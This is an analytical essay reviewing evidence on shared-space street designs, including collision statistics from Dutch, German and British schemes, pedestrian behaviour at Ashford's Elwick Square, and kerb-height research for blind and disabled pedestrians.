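In 2003 the town of Haren, near Groningen, rebuilt its main shopping street, the Rijksstraatweg, and two junctions on it. Pedestrians and vehicles now share one level. The street is surfaced with asphalt and the junctions with paving, and occasional fences, trees and lamp posts keep cars out of the pedestrian area. About 8,000 vehicles a day use the street, roughly half as many as at De Drift. Collisions fell from 35 in the three years before the work, three of them with injuries, to 17 in the three years after it, none with injuries.

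If the old injury rate had continued, the chance of three years without an injury collision would have been about 5 per cent. Works That Work reports smaller but still encouraging falls, of 46 per cent in accidents and 83 per cent in injuries. An 83 per cent fall means that somebody was still hurt, so the article must be using a different period.

The main reason to be careful with such falls is regression to the mean. A street's collision count varies from year to year even if the street never changes. Councils tend to rebuild streets after unusually bad years, which are likely to be followed by more ordinary ones. The count is therefore likely to fall whatever the council does, and the new design gets the credit. Churchill, Stipdonk and Bijleveld (2010), in *Effects of roundabouts on road casualties in the Netherlands*, describe regression to the mean as the main factor that researchers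 discuss when they criticise simple before-and-after comparisons.

Haren's collision count swung widely even before the street was rebuilt, falling 63 per cent from 19 in 2001 to 7 in 2002. (Edquist and Corben's yearly table puts these counts two years earlier, but their text dates the work to 2003, and the totals match only if the whole row moves forward by two years.) If Haren had rebuilt the street at the end of 2001, comparing those two years would have made the scheme look highly successful.

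A longer "before" period reduces the risk of mistaking regression to the mean for a real improvement. The street averaged 13.3 collisions a year from 1997 to 2002, more than its average for the last three of those years, so the three-year baseline was not unusually bad and regression to the mean does not explain Haren's improvement. A general fall in Dutch collisions might explain some of it, but we cannot say how much without a similar, unchanged street for comparison. Collisions would also have fallen if pedestrians kept out of drivers' way.

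### The Laweiplein and the effect of roundabouts

The Laweiplein has the most detailed record. Monderman turned it from a signalled crossroads into a roundabout inside a public square, with fountains and courtesy crossings. Cyclists can keep to the edge and use the crossings or ride among the cars. Moody and Melia date the scheme to 2000, but Works That Work dates it to 2001. The NHL, a university of applied sciences in Leeuwarden, published the official evaluation in 2007, and Edquist and Corben reprint its crash table. In that table, 1998–2000 is the period just before the work and 2001–2003 is the reconstruction period, so the first full year after the rebuilding was 2004.

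| Period | Serious injury | Minor injury | Damage only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–97 | 2 | 7 | 17 | 26 |
| 1998–2000 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 31 |
| 2001–03 (reconstruction) | 0 | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| 2004–06 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Nobody died at the junction in any of these years. Injury collisions fell from nine to four between the first two periods, before the junction was changed, but chance does not explain the later fall to zero. The thirteen injury collisions of 1995–2000 imply an average of about 6.5 every three years, and with that average the probability of a three-year period with none is about 0.15 per cent. Peak-hour traffic grew from 1,407 vehicles in 2000 to 1,854 in 2005, yet the average delay fell from 50 seconds under the signals to between 15 and 30 seconds.

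The Drachten data are hard to interpret because the redesign removed most of the signs and markings and also replaced signals with a roundabout. A roundabout makes a junction safer whether or not it has shared-space features. Cars have to turn, so they slow down, and those that do collide tend to do so at a shallow angle.

Dutch researchers have measured this effect many times. Churchill and colleagues studied all 2,009 roundabouts built in the Netherlands between 1999 and 2005 and found about 76 per cent fewer deaths and 46 per cent fewer people killed or seriously injured. An earlier SWOV study, which corrected for the general trend, found 47 per cent fewer accidents and 71 per cent fewer casualties where a roundabout replaced a junction. These averages include junctions that never had signals. For junctions that did have signals, Churchill and colleagues cite a 2002 Dutch evaluation that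 found 60 per cent fewer casualties and an American study that found 68 per cent fewer after allowing for regression to the mean.

If an ordinary roundabout would have cut injury collisions at the Laweiplein by 60 per cent, about 2.6 would be expected over three years, with about a 7 per cent chance of none. With the quieter years 1998–2000 as the baseline, the expected number is 1.6 and the chance of none is 20 per cent. So a good conventional roundabout might have achieved about the same injury record with some luck. Gerlach, Methorst and colleagues similarly concluded that the improvement was neither mainly nor solely due to the principle of shared space.

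Collisions of all kinds are better evidence for Monderman. At the old rate there would have been about 28 in three years, and SWOV's 47 per cent reduction would leave about 15. There were four, and if 15 were expected, the chance of four or fewer is less than one in a thousand. Poorer recording could explain some of the gap. Churchill and colleagues report that the share of hospitalised casualties missing from police records of motor-vehicle crashes rose from 27 per cent in 1993 to 41 per cent in 2008, and police probably miss an even larger share of collisions that only damage vehicles. But recorded collisions at De Drift, in the same town, did not fall over the same years, so poorer recording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The absence of signs and markings may have made drivers more careful than they are at other roundabouts, or the square may have had a better layout than most.

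Works That Work reports a smaller fall at the Laweiplein, with accidents and serious accidents both down 50 per cent in 2000–2008 compared with the years before. The later period includes the reconstruction, when collisions were still fairly common, which would at least partly explain the smaller fall.

Roundabouts also benefit cyclists less than other road users. In the 1993 SWOV figures that Churchill and colleagues list, casualties fell by 95 per cent among car occupants and 89 per cent among pedestrians, but only 30 per cent among cyclists. A Belgian study found that injuries to cyclists rose by 27 per cent. The Laweiplein's totals do not separate the kinds of road user, so we cannot tell whether the benefit there was similarly uneven.

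### Bohmte

Bohmte, in Lower Saxony, has about 13,500 inhabitants, and its main street carried 12,600 vehicles a day. As part of the European Shared Space project, Bohmte removed the separation between vehicles and pedestrians and built a roundabout at the main junction, finishing in 2008. The project's final report contains no collision figures. Edquist and Corben rely on a 2009 German evaluation, partly through another author's account of it. According to that evaluation, injury crashes fell relative to the wider district, while damage-only crashes rose somewhat.

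"Somewhat" may understate the rise in collisions. There were 31 in the four years from 2004 to 2007, and 12 in the first eight months of 2009. At the old rate, eight months would have brought about five, and the chance of 12 or more would be under 1 per cent. Nobody was injured in those eight months, but the old rate would have produced only about one injury collision, so this means very little. More scraped cars and fewer injured people would be a sensible trade, and we would expect it if drivers were slower but more confused, but eight months at one site is not enough to show that it happened. The street also carried fewer lorries afterwards, perhaps partly because of a new highway bypass, and fewer lorries should mean fewer serious injuries under any design.

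### Other sites and the need for comparison

Results from the less famous schemes are just as mixed. In the Dutch market town of Oosterwolde, a junction redesigned to have no signals, signs or lines had eight collisions in the five years before the change and nine in the three years after it, one of which caused a serious injury. Hamilton-Baillie wrote that speeds and serious accidents had fallen there, but gave no source. At another Drachten crossroads, De Kaden and Dwassva, the town removed the signals, and the collision rate was higher than it had expected. It then cut the speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, a conventional measure. In the village of Opeinde, where the road was narrowed and its kerbs removed, collisions fell from 32 in five years, one of them fatal, to six in three years, none with an injury. The Danish town of Christiansfeld had averaged three crashes a year that killed or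 seriously injured someone, and had none in the three years after it removed the usual traffic engineering from its central junction.

Christiansfeld's result is too large to be ordinary luck, since the old rate of three such crashes a year implies nine in three years. But that rate is very high for one junction, and a town might well rebuild a junction because of a few exceptionally bad years. The published summary does not say how long the "before" period was, so we cannot check whether that happened here.

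Officials' statements are not much help either. In Ashford, the county council's website reported a 44 per cent fall in accidents in 2009, and the next year it quoted a councillor who called the area "accident-free" since its launch. A local newspaper then obtained police statistics showing three crashes in 2009 and three in 2010. Edquist and Corben found no official evaluation of the scheme, which had won several planning awards.

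Kensington High Street in London shows why collision figures need a comparison. In 2000 the borough began removing guard rails and many signs, straightening the crossings and widening the footway. The street kept its signals and its separate areas for vehicles and pedestrians, so it is not a shared space, though advocates often mention it. Collisions fell by 48.6 per cent over the first two years of figures, but they also fell by 37.2 per cent in the borough as a whole, so the street improved by about 18 per cent relative to the borough. Pedestrian collisions fell by 43 per cent over three years, compared with 17 per cent across London. Bicycle collisions fell slightly less than in the rest of the borough, possibly because more people were cycling.

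British streets that kept their kerbs and signals made similar gains. In the Mixed Priority Routes programme, ten busy high streets got narrower carriageways, informal crossings and better places to park and load. Casualty crashes fell by between zero and 63 per cent, compared with the fall of about 17 per cent expected from the trend on urban roads. According to the programme's final report, other schemes had achieved similar reductions for less money, though without trying to improve the look of the street. Councils can therefore reduce casualties without making drivers uncertain, and only a direct comparison would show whether uncertainty adds anything.

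Traffic volume may explain some of these differences. Moody and Melia report that the consultants MVA reviewed earlier evidence and found mixed results for casualties, with two Dutch studies suggesting that risk rises with traffic. Haren, with 8,000 vehicles a day, did better than De Drift, with about 15,000, which fits those two studies. The Laweiplein had far more traffic than either and did best of all, but it also had the roundabout.

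### Speed

Every passing car provides a speed reading, so researchers can learn in days what would take years to learn from collisions. Nota says that speeds in shared spaces fall by 40 per cent on average, but Works That Work gives no measurements to support this. After Norrköping in Sweden rebuilt a central square with brick paving, benches and a fountain, mean speeds there were between 16 and 21 km/h, with 13,500 vehicles a day. Drivers can stop within a few car lengths at those speeds, but the speeds before the rebuilding were not reported. In Ashford, where the new limit was 20 mph, drivers averaged about 25 mph.

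MVA's study of ten British sites was the most systematic attempt to connect speed with design. Sites that scored higher on its "shared space rating" had lower vehicle speeds, and Moody and Melia say MVA implied in its commentary that the design had caused the difference.

Moody and Melia raise the possibility that engineers picked streets where traffic was already slow, which could account for a sizeable gap in speed. As a hypothetical example, there are ten streets where kerbs have no effect on speed. People drive at 18 mph on the five narrow streets and 26 mph on the five wide ones. If engineers remove the kerbs from four narrow streets and one wide one, the kerbless streets average 19.6 mph and the others 24.4 mph, a gap of nearly 5 mph that the kerbs did not cause.

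A larger study could control for road width, but with only ten sites MVA could hardly have separated the effects of width, bends, traffic volume and demarcation. The study needed speeds from the same streets before and after the change, ideally alongside speeds from similar streets that stayed as they were. The association is still some evidence for shared space, since the theory would have been weakened if the sites with the highest ratings had been the fastest.

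Another approach is to remove a single feature, as some British towns did with traffic signals. Edquist and Corben describe three short trials in which councils switched the signals off without rebuilding the junction. Hourly traffic ranged from 2,000 vehicles and 200 pedestrians at one junction to 600 vehicles and 3,000 pedestrians at another. Vehicle delays fell markedly at all three, and pedestrians crossed somewhat faster. Moody and Melia add that at the Bristol sites, where the council ran its experiment in March 2010, most pedestrians thought the signals had been safer and easier to use. The trials are good evidence that signals delay people, but they were far too short to measure any effect on collisions.

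In discussing lines on the road, Edquist and Corben draw on a 2009 review of speed research by Edquist and colleagues. Drivers speed up when centre lines and edge lines are clearer, and they slow down where a road is narrow or merely looks narrow. This supports Monderman on the direction of the effect. Drivers also slow down where they cannot see far ahead, but not enough for shared space, because they still could not stop in time if something came out of the hidden area.

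### Estimating collisions from near misses

Since serious collisions are so rare at any one place, some researchers count near misses instead. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains that researchers usually check whether a measure of near misses predicts collisions by seeing how well it correlates with accident counts, but those counts are incomplete, and the ratio of near misses to accidents may not be stable. In 2006 Songchitruksa and Tarko avoided this problem by using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events rarer than any in the data. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. On roads, it can be used to estimate how often collisions happen from observed near misses.

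Orsini, Batista and colleagues (2023), in *Before-after safety analysis of a shared space implementation*, applied this to a single street. They filmed it on one day before the conversion and one day after it, and used partly automatic software to extract the path of each road user. They identified conflicts with a new measure, the time to avoided collision point, and fitted a Lomax distribution to model how conflicts relate to crashes. This distribution has a long tail, so it leaves some probability for events much worse than any on the film. The probability that a value exceeds x is

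P(X > x) = (1 + x/λ)^(−α)

where λ sets the scale and α determines how quickly the tail thins out. They found that the shared space significantly reduced the estimated risk of a crash, in line with the changes they saw in speeds and in where people went.

The method needs only days of film, but the result depends heavily on the shape of the tail, where there are no observations. Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that a camera records 200 conflicts a day in which two people come within 3 seconds of colliding. Let x be how far below 3 seconds they get, so that a collision happens when x reaches 3, and let λ be 1 second. If the estimate of α is 9, the chance that a conflict ends in a collision is 4^(−9), and the street can expect about 0.28 collisions a year. If the estimate is 10, the expected number falls by three quarters, to 0.07.

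The two days of film may also have differed in weather or day of the week, and one day cannot show whether drivers relax as they get used to a street. De Drift, for example, would have looked excellent on almost any day in 2000. Orsini and colleagues present the case mainly to demonstrate the procedure, and they use its limitations to draw lessons for practitioners. Their study is the most careful attempt here to measure risk directly, and its results favour shared space, but it covers only one site.

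### The Dutch institute's verdict

More recent Dutch findings on roundabouts partly conflict with the idea that uncertainty makes people safer. DutchNews.nl (2025) reported a study in which the consultancy Goudappel criticised the variety of roundabout designs and priority rules, sometimes within one council area, because road users constantly have to work out what each roundabout requires. According to the study, uniform rules would reduce both confusion and accidents. Another result is closer to Monderman's view. Roundabouts with two-way cycle paths were slightly safer than those with one-way paths, partly because drivers know that a cyclist may come from either side. The two-way roundabouts also tend to have extra safety measures, so drivers' alertness may explain only part of the difference.

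Neither finding is about shared space itself. The Netherlands has the longest experience with it, and its road safety institute, SWOV, has remained unconvinced. While the idea was spreading, the Dutch cycling magazine Fietsverkeer reported that SWOV wanted more research before giving an opinion. In its later fact sheet, SWOV still treats the question as open and holds that councils need an answer before they can justify introducing shared space widely.

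## Whether pedestrians share the street or keep out of the way

Collisions on Haren's main street fell by half after it became a shared space. The police figures would look the same whether drivers had become more careful or pedestrians had started to hurry across, wait for every car to pass, or go another way.

Suppose that 1,000 people cross a street each day and that cars injure six of them a year, three of whom are among the 300 slowest and least steady walkers. If the council removes the kerbs and those 300 people stay away, injuries fall to three a year even though drivers behave as they did before. The injury rate also falls, from 6 to 4.3 a year per 1,000 daily walkers, because the people who left were the ones most at risk. Holmes writes in *Accidents by Design*, a report critical of shared space, that British records have no official category for courtesy crossings and so do not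 identify collisions that happen on them.

Researchers can learn more by watching people. Careful drivers often give way, and pedestrians walk straight to where they are going. Intimidated pedestrians wait, make detours or run. Counting pedestrians before and after the change can show whether some have stopped coming. Kaparias, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *Analysing the perceptions of pedestrians and drivers to shared space*, warn that pedestrians who feel unsafe will probably walk along the margins or avoid the street. The middle is then left to vehicles, much as if the kerbs were still there.

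### Elwick Square

Ashford's scheme had a good reputation among designers. The trade magazine Placemaking (2010) credited it with halving traffic speeds to around 20 mph or less, and listed Elwick Square among its popular new public spaces. About 11,000 vehicles a day cross the square. It has a level surface of granite setts with almost nothing on it except lamp posts, and there are courtesy crossings where the roads enter.

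Moody and Melia filmed the square in early 2011 and plotted each pedestrian's path on a map. Before collecting data, they divided the square into three zones: the central area where people could fully share space with traffic, the strip where a conventional street would have its pavement, and the courtesy crossings. They recorded 281 movements and set aside those that stayed entirely on the pavement strip, which left 179 crossings.

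Of these, 56 per cent went round the edge of the square. Most people used the courtesy crossings even though this made their route longer. Those who entered the central area tended to cross at its narrowest point, where there was only one stream of traffic. People ran in 17 per cent of all crossing movements and in 24 per cent of those in the central area.

When a pedestrian's path conflicted with a vehicle's, the pedestrian gave way first in 72 per cent of cases. Sometimes the driver then stopped too, but in 52 per cent of all conflicts the pedestrian waited at the edge until the traffic had gone. Drivers gave way first only a little more often at the courtesy crossings, in 37 per cent of conflicts. Most pedestrians, but not most drivers, treated these crossings like zebra crossings, where British drivers must stop.

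The film alone does not prove that people were frightened. Some may have been heading for a shop on the edge of the square or running for a train at the nearby station. The film is good evidence that people did not move freely around the new square, but we cannot tell whether they moved less freely than before, because there was no film of the old layout. That layout was a one-way ring road with guardrails and signals, where pedestrians surely had less freedom to wander.

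Moody and Melia approached every fifth person passing through on three weekdays and interviewed 144 people. Of those interviewed, 72 per cent said they were sometimes worried about sharing the space, 78 per cent felt they had less priority than vehicles, and 64 per cent would have preferred traditional pavements and signalled crossings. Several said they kept to the edges to avoid traffic. Among the 124 who compared the square with the old layout, 80 per cent had felt safer before and 14 per cent had not. These comparisons rely on memories more than two years old and measure only perceived safety, but poor memory is unlikely to explain so wide a margin.

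Anxiety was much more common among women (91 per cent) than among men (58 per cent). Since the overall figure was 72 per cent, about 57 per cent of the interviewees must have been men. Women may have been avoiding the square, but men may also have been more likely to walk that way or to stop for an interviewer.

Advocates often reply that people need time to get used to a new street. Hamilton-Baillie told Placemaking that shared-space schemes are rarely popular in their first months. One person interviewed in Ashford had avoided the area for a long time before starting to get used to it. However, 83 per cent of daily users of the square wanted changes to its layout, compared with 56 per cent of those who used it less than once a week. Daily users may include more people who have no other way to get to work, but regular use had clearly not made most of them happy with the layout.

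The film and interviews could not include people who had stopped using the square. A few interviewees said they knew such people, and one parent had stopped letting a child walk to school alone through the square. The child loses some independence and the parent loses time, yet this kind of avoidance makes the collision figures look better. Nobody knows how many people in Ashford it affected. The people most likely to stay away include blind people, who cannot negotiate by eye contact. In 2020, according to Local Transport Today's *Revamp for Ashford shared space*, the borough council was planning changes to the scheme.

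### The dispute over desire lines

MVA studied the same square as one of its ten British sites and reached the opposite conclusion. It reported that 100 per cent of pedestrians there followed their desire lines, the routes people would take if nothing got in their way. The Department for Transport's guidance then claimed that reducing demarcations encourages people to move more freely and follow those lines.

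MVA's researchers drew five desire lines for each site after observing how pedestrians moved there, and their figure for Ashford came from 30 observations. Moody and Melia called the method "idiosyncratic" in a 2011 working paper. Lines drawn this way can hide the detours people make to avoid cars. If the direct route between two streets across a square is 40 m long, but everybody walks 55 m round the edge to avoid the cars, a researcher who draws the lines where people walk will draw one round the edge and find that everybody is following a desire line.

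Moody and Melia suggest that the results differ because MVA may have filmed on an unusual day, perhaps with less traffic, or may have drawn the lines in a way that allowed for detours. The small sample alone cannot explain the difference. Even if only a quarter of pedestrians were making detours, the chance of finding none among 30 people walking independently would be 0.75³⁰, or about 1 in 5,600.

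MVA's approach has some merit, since a researcher who draws lines in advance has to guess where people want to go. The method also didn't entirely determine the result, because people's use of the space varied between the ten sites. It was lower where there was more traffic, and where there were kerbs or a strong colour contrast between carriageway and footway. But MVA did not find the link the guidance needed, a robust one between how people used the space and the street's overall "shared space rating".

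The two studies agree that pedestrians give way to vehicles more often than vehicles give way to them, which MVA found at most of its sites. MVA also found in interviews that Elwick Square was unpopular, possibly because of its width or the volume of traffic. However, MVA did not ask people who had known a street before its conversion what they thought of the change.

MVA's findings also count against advocates' claim that pedestrians and drivers negotiate by eye contact. The researchers observed no instances of this, according to a passage in the Department's guidance quoted by Road Safety GB, a British road safety organisation. Pedestrians and drivers may instead read each other's movements, such as a car slowing down or someone stepping forward.

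The argument became public in the trade journal Local Transport Today. In January 2011 the journal had carried a report by Thomas (2011), *No longer a question of faith*, on a conference where MVA's project manager, Stuart Reid, said that a well-designed scheme can significantly change how street users interact. That December, Melia attacked the Department's guidance in an opinion piece, *The DfT's shared space guidance is based on flawed research and political spin* (2011). Reid's reply two weeks later, *DfT's shared space guidance is objective and based on sound research* (2011), defended the research and the guidance. Melia (2012), in *Shared space shouldn't be the default option for street design*, answered that Moody had done the research in Ashford, while the criticism of MVA and the more political opinions were mainly his own. A reader can therefore reject Melia's view of the guidance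 and still accept Moody's film evidence.

### What makes people willing to share

Ashford is a single square, so studying it can't show which of its features put people off. Kaparias, Bell and colleagues studied this question with an online survey, as part of the monitoring of Exhibition Road in London. They described imaginary shared spaces that differed in seven ways, such as whether traffic was light or heavy and whether there was a "safe zone" that vehicles could not enter. Each feature had two options, which made 128 combinations, and the researchers used 16 of them to avoid boring respondents. Respondents said whether they would be comfortable walking in each space. The 871 usable responses contained 12,635 answers, of which 51 per cent were yes.

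The researchers then fitted a logit model, which in its usual form is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability that someone feels comfortable, each x is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is not, and each b measures how much that feature matters. If heavy traffic had a b of −1, for example, it would cut a 50 per cent chance of comfort to about 27 per cent.

Traffic volume affected pedestrians' comfort most, followed by safe zones and lighting. More people on foot, a dry surface, trees and seats also helped. Men were more comfortable than women, and people over 50 were the least comfortable age group, which broadly matches the pattern in Ashford. Elwick Square had heavy traffic and no planting or street furniture to create a safe zone, so the survey would have predicted much of its unpopularity.

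Heavy traffic also seemed to bother people less when there were many other pedestrians. That is plausible, but with only 16 scenarios, the study cannot separate the combined effect of traffic and pedestrian numbers from that of safe zones and seating, or of lighting and trees. The sample is another weakness, since 72 per cent of respondents were under 30 and only five used a wheelchair. A more typical group would probably have been less willing to share the street.

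A parallel survey of 298 drivers had a nearly opposite result. Drivers were less willing to share a street that had many pedestrians, and the presence of many children and elderly people deterred them most. This reluctance is good for shared space if it makes drivers slow down or go elsewhere, but bad if they respond by asserting themselves, and we can't tell from a survey which they would do.

Bristol's signal switch-off took place on real streets, with about 600 vehicles an hour in both directions combined. Pedestrians' views varied between the two sites, but most thought the signals had been safer. Because the trial changed nothing else about the street, people were fairly clearly objecting to the loss of the signals. They may partly have missed what they were used to, and a council that also narrowed the road or widened the footway might have had a better response.

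### Streets where pedestrians do share

Hammond and Musselwhite (2012), in *The attitudes, perceptions and concerns of pedestrians and vulnerable road users*, deliberately chose a street unlike Elwick Square. Widemarsh Street in Hereford, which Hamilton-Baillie helped to design, has between 14,000 and 21,000 pedestrians a day. The street is closed to most vehicles between 10 a.m. and 4.30 p.m., and they interviewed people only in the hours when traffic could enter. They give a weekly traffic flow of about 122,000, which would make the street busier than De Drift, but the figure may be a count of pedestrians, since it is close to a week's total for them. Like Moody, they approached every fifth passer-by.

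| | Elwick Square, Ashford | Widemarsh Street, Hereford |
|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 144 | 100 |
| Felt they had less priority than vehicles | 78% | 50% |
| Saw it as a place to stop and socialise | 33% | 57% |
| Those who knew the old layout | 80% had felt safer before | 74% preferred the new layout |

The questions were not identical, and people may prefer a layout more for its paving than for its safety. About half of the people approached in Hereford refused to take part, and Hammond and Musselwhite acknowledge that those who stopped were probably the more relaxed ones. Even so, the gap is large, and the obvious difference between the two places is traffic. Hereford also kept a low kerb, so its success is not evidence for a level surface. Some people there still walked where the pavement used to be, and one participant with impaired mobility admitted not knowing how to use the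 street as shared space.

The most direct evidence against avoidance comes from Auckland. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (Wang, Worrall and Hespanhol, 2022) cites a study of the city centre which found that after the change more people came on foot, did more there and stayed longer. A street that frightened most people would be unlikely to attract more of them. However, a small group may have stopped coming even though the total rose, if newcomers outnumbered them.

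Another favourable result concerns the gaps in traffic that pedestrians accept when crossing. Kaparias, Hirani and colleagues (2016), in *Pedestrian gap acceptance behavior in street designs with elements of shared space*, found that elderly people and people with children seemed to benefit most, and no longer appeared less comfortable crossing than anyone else. This runs against the pattern in Ashford. The result is based on what people did in a real street, but it cannot include anyone too nervous to cross there.

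Pedestrians also make way for vehicles in places where they seem at ease. Wang and colleagues analysed videos from a small electric car that a person drove through shared areas of the University of Sydney at about 7.6 km/h, a slow jog. Pedestrians changed their path for the car in 36 per cent of the 304 recorded reactions and stopped for it in 7 per cent. Some smiled, and one man halted a ball game and waved the car through. Giving way at that speed looks like ordinary politeness, so the 72 per cent figure from Ashford is worrying mainly because people there were also running, taking detours and reporting anxiety.

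Driver yielding and pedestrian numbers probably reinforce each other. At MVA's ten sites, drivers gave way less often where there were more vehicles and more often where there were more people on foot. If a street starts with plenty of walkers, drivers yield, walking becomes pleasant and more people come. If it starts with a steady stream of cars, drivers keep going, nervous people leave, and drivers have even fewer reasons to stop. Removing the kerbs may do little to turn a street dominated by cars into one where drivers yield. Elwick Square had 723 to 863 vehicles an hour during the interviews, about eight times the flow at which people stop occupying a street and start crossing it.

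A council that wants people to share a busy street therefore has to cut its traffic and speeds, and those changes would help pedestrians on a conventional street too. In Hereford, focus group participants said without prompting that they would rather have no vehicles in the street.

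## Blind and disabled pedestrians

Cutting the traffic on a shared street would help blind people too, but they would still lack the kerb that marks where the road begins on a conventional street. Childs, Thomas, Sharp and colleagues (2010), in *Can shared surfaces be safely negotiated by blind and partially sighted people?*, call kerbs one of the key references that blind and partially sighted people use to know that they are away from vehicles and to find their way around. A council that removes a kerb to make drivers less sure of themselves has the same effect on blind pedestrians.

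### Finding the edge of the road

People who use a long white cane sweep its tip from side to side about a step ahead. When the tip drops over a kerb or hits one, they have roughly a second to stop. They also keep the tip against a kerb or wall to walk in a straight line, which is hard without sight. A guide dog steers its owner round obstacles and stops at kerbs, but the owner has to know the route and decide when to cross, mostly by listening. *Seeing streets differently* (2021), from the Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB), lists other cues, including building lines, pedestrian crossings, the sound of vehicles and tactile paving, whose raised pattern people can feel with their feet or a cane.

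Blind pedestrians can take only a small part in the negotiation that shared space relies on. If a driver stops and waves a blind man across, the man cannot see the wave. If the car is quiet, he may not know that it has stopped, or that another is coming round it. He can signal clearly by holding out his cane and stepping forward, but he cannot check whether the driver is looking. At a crossing with signals, he can tell from a sound or a small rotating cone under the push-button box when the traffic has a red light. He still relies on drivers to obey it, but they don't have to notice him and work out what he wants.

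Blind people can partly follow traffic by listening. But slow cars make less tyre noise than fast ones, and electric cars have almost no engine noise, so slowing traffic may also make it harder to hear.

In 2019, Brown and Norgate recorded what five people noticed as they moved through the Poynton scheme. Edwards, Csontos and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *The Impact of Changes in Active Travel Infrastructure on Disabled People*. Cane users had no kerb to touch, and their canes often reached into the carriageway. They feared wandering into traffic without knowing it, and found electric vehicles especially hard to detect. Street furniture blocked their way and pushed them closer to the vehicles. The participants considered shared spaces unsuitable for travelling alone. A sample of five is too small to show how common these problems are, but the difficulty they described follows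 directly from how a cane works. Edwards and colleagues also cite a review of 43 studies, which found that missing kerbs make it hard for visually impaired people to tell the pedestrian area from the road.

### How high a kerb has to be

Some designers compromised by keeping a low kerb. Sue Sharp, then head of policy at the charity Guide Dogs, says in its *Kerbs need to be at least 60mm high* that they feared a normal kerb would separate the road from the pavement too clearly for drivers to change their behaviour. She says many schemes therefore had kerbs of 30 to 50 mm. By comparison, kerbs in a recent survey of Edinburgh streets averaged 91 mm. Guide Dogs doubted that blind people could find the low kerbs, and commissioned University College London (UCL) to test them.

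Childs and his colleagues ran the trial in 2009 in PAMELA, an indoor laboratory where researchers can build sections of pavement. Transport Scotland, the Scottish government's transport agency, describes and criticises the work in its report *Kerb heights* (2025). The 36 participants all had impaired sight, and included cane users and guide dog users who went out on their own. They approached kerbs between 20 and 120 mm high, head-on or at 45 degrees, and rated how sure they were that they had detected each one. Thirteen missed a 20 mm kerb, two missed a 40 mm kerb and one missed a 50 mm kerb. According to Guide Dogs, nobody missed a kerb of 60 mm or more in any trial.

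The threshold of 60 mm has since become a common reference point. *Common kerb profiles*, from Wheels for Wellbeing, a charity for disabled cyclists, also gives it as the height below which some blind people cannot detect a kerb. However, the trial cannot show that 60 mm is safer than 50 mm, because if one person in 36 would miss a 60 mm kerb, there would still be about a 36 per cent chance that nobody in a group of 36 did so. The difference between 20 mm and 60 mm is far too large to be due to chance.

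Rare misses matter because people meet kerbs so often. A blind woman who missed one kerb in 36 and stepped off two a day would walk into the road without knowing it about every eighteen days. She might do better on a familiar street, where she would expect the kerb, or worse, because the laboratory participants knew they were there to find kerbs and had no traffic or rain to distract them.

Participants were more confident stepping up a kerb than stepping down one. This is a safety concern because a pedestrian who steps down is usually leaving the pavement. Transport Scotland found the same pattern in its own experiment, where a guide dog noticed one 25 mm kerb on the way up but apparently not on the way down, though its owner felt it.

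Transport Scotland criticises the UCL trial for relying on simple self-ratings and for including nobody with a physical impairment. It also says the apparent advantage of one kerb shape over another may reflect the order in which people tried them. These criticisms are fair, but the count of missed kerbs does not depend much on how people rated their confidence.

### Marking the edge without a kerb

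A strip of tactile paving could in principle mark where the traffic begins without a kerb. Blind pedestrians could feel it underfoot, but drivers would barely notice it, so they would still lack the reassurance a kerb gives them.

Childs and colleagues tested this idea in the same laboratory, this time with people who had mobility impairments as well as blind and partially sighted people. Participants walked from one point to another, sometimes meeting a test surface, and then rated how easily they had detected or crossed it. The surfaces included slopes, roughened paving, kerbs, blister paving (rows of small domes) and corduroy paving (raised parallel bars). No surface 400 mm wide was detectable to everyone. Some people wanted steeper slopes and others wanted gentler ones. Blind people could not reliably detect kerbs under 60 mm, which wheelchair users still found an obstacle.

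A simple calculation shows why a 400 mm strip is too narrow. Suppose somebody takes 70 cm steps in 25 cm shoes and walks straight at the strip. Their whole foot lands on it only if the heel comes down in the first 15 cm, which happens in about one approach in five. On an 800 mm strip, the chance rises to nearly four in five. People can also feel bumps under part of a foot, and a cane may catch them, but a single light contact is easy to miss.

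Even a pedestrian who finds the strip may not know what it means. In research for TRL's *Accessible public realm*, 76 per cent of users correctly understood blister paving, but only 49 per cent understood corduroy. On site visits, participants had much more trouble telling corduroy from other paving with raised lines than recognising blisters. But some visually impaired people whose accounts Edwards and colleagues review said that blister paving had pointed them the wrong way and led them into the carriageway.

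Exhibition Road in London has a single surface with a corduroy strip. MVA Consultancy's *Exhibition Road Corduroy Delineator Testing* describes how the borough hired MVA to test on the street itself whether blind people could detect the strip when approaching at a narrow angle, and whether people with mobility impairments could cross it. UCL had recommended tests at narrower angles than it had used in the laboratory. The angle matters because blind pedestrians usually drift towards the road while walking along the street, rather than walking straight at it. To find enough participants, MVA contacted over 220 organisations and individuals.

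### The needs of wheelchair users

Disabled people do not all want the same street design. MVA interviewed people with a range of disabilities for its study of British schemes. According to Moody and Melia, visually impaired people preferred raised kerbs and the other groups preferred a flat surface, though everyone liked wide pavements and quieter streets. MVA graphed these results despite very small samples. Moody and Melia do not think the figures are statistically valid, but they note that they agree with earlier research by Guide Dogs.

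Researchers in the Scottish experiment tried to measure the conflict using two adjustable platforms with a kerb between them. Participants crossed in both directions, with 14 combinations of kerb shape and height in random order. After each kerb, they rated the workload on the NASA Task Load Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and covers factors such as mental demand, physical demand and frustration. The scores below are for a square-edged kerb.

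| Kerb height | Wheelchair and walking-stick users | Cane and guide dog users | People with partial sight | No impairment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mm | 15 | 40 | 31 | 4 |
| 50 mm | 29 | 17 | 17 | 5 |
| 60 mm | 47 | 17 | 17 | 8 |
| 100 mm | 62 | 34 | 25 | 9 |

The study had only 15 participants, including three in the group with the least sight and two in the group with the most severe physical impairments. Transport Scotland recruited them through disability organisations and did not balance them by age or sex. The pattern is still fairly easy to explain, because people who cannot see kerbs have to concentrate at low ones, and people on wheels have to work to get over high ones. One wheelchair user could not get over a square 50 mm kerb without attaching a third wheel to the chair, and could not manage 60 mm even with it.

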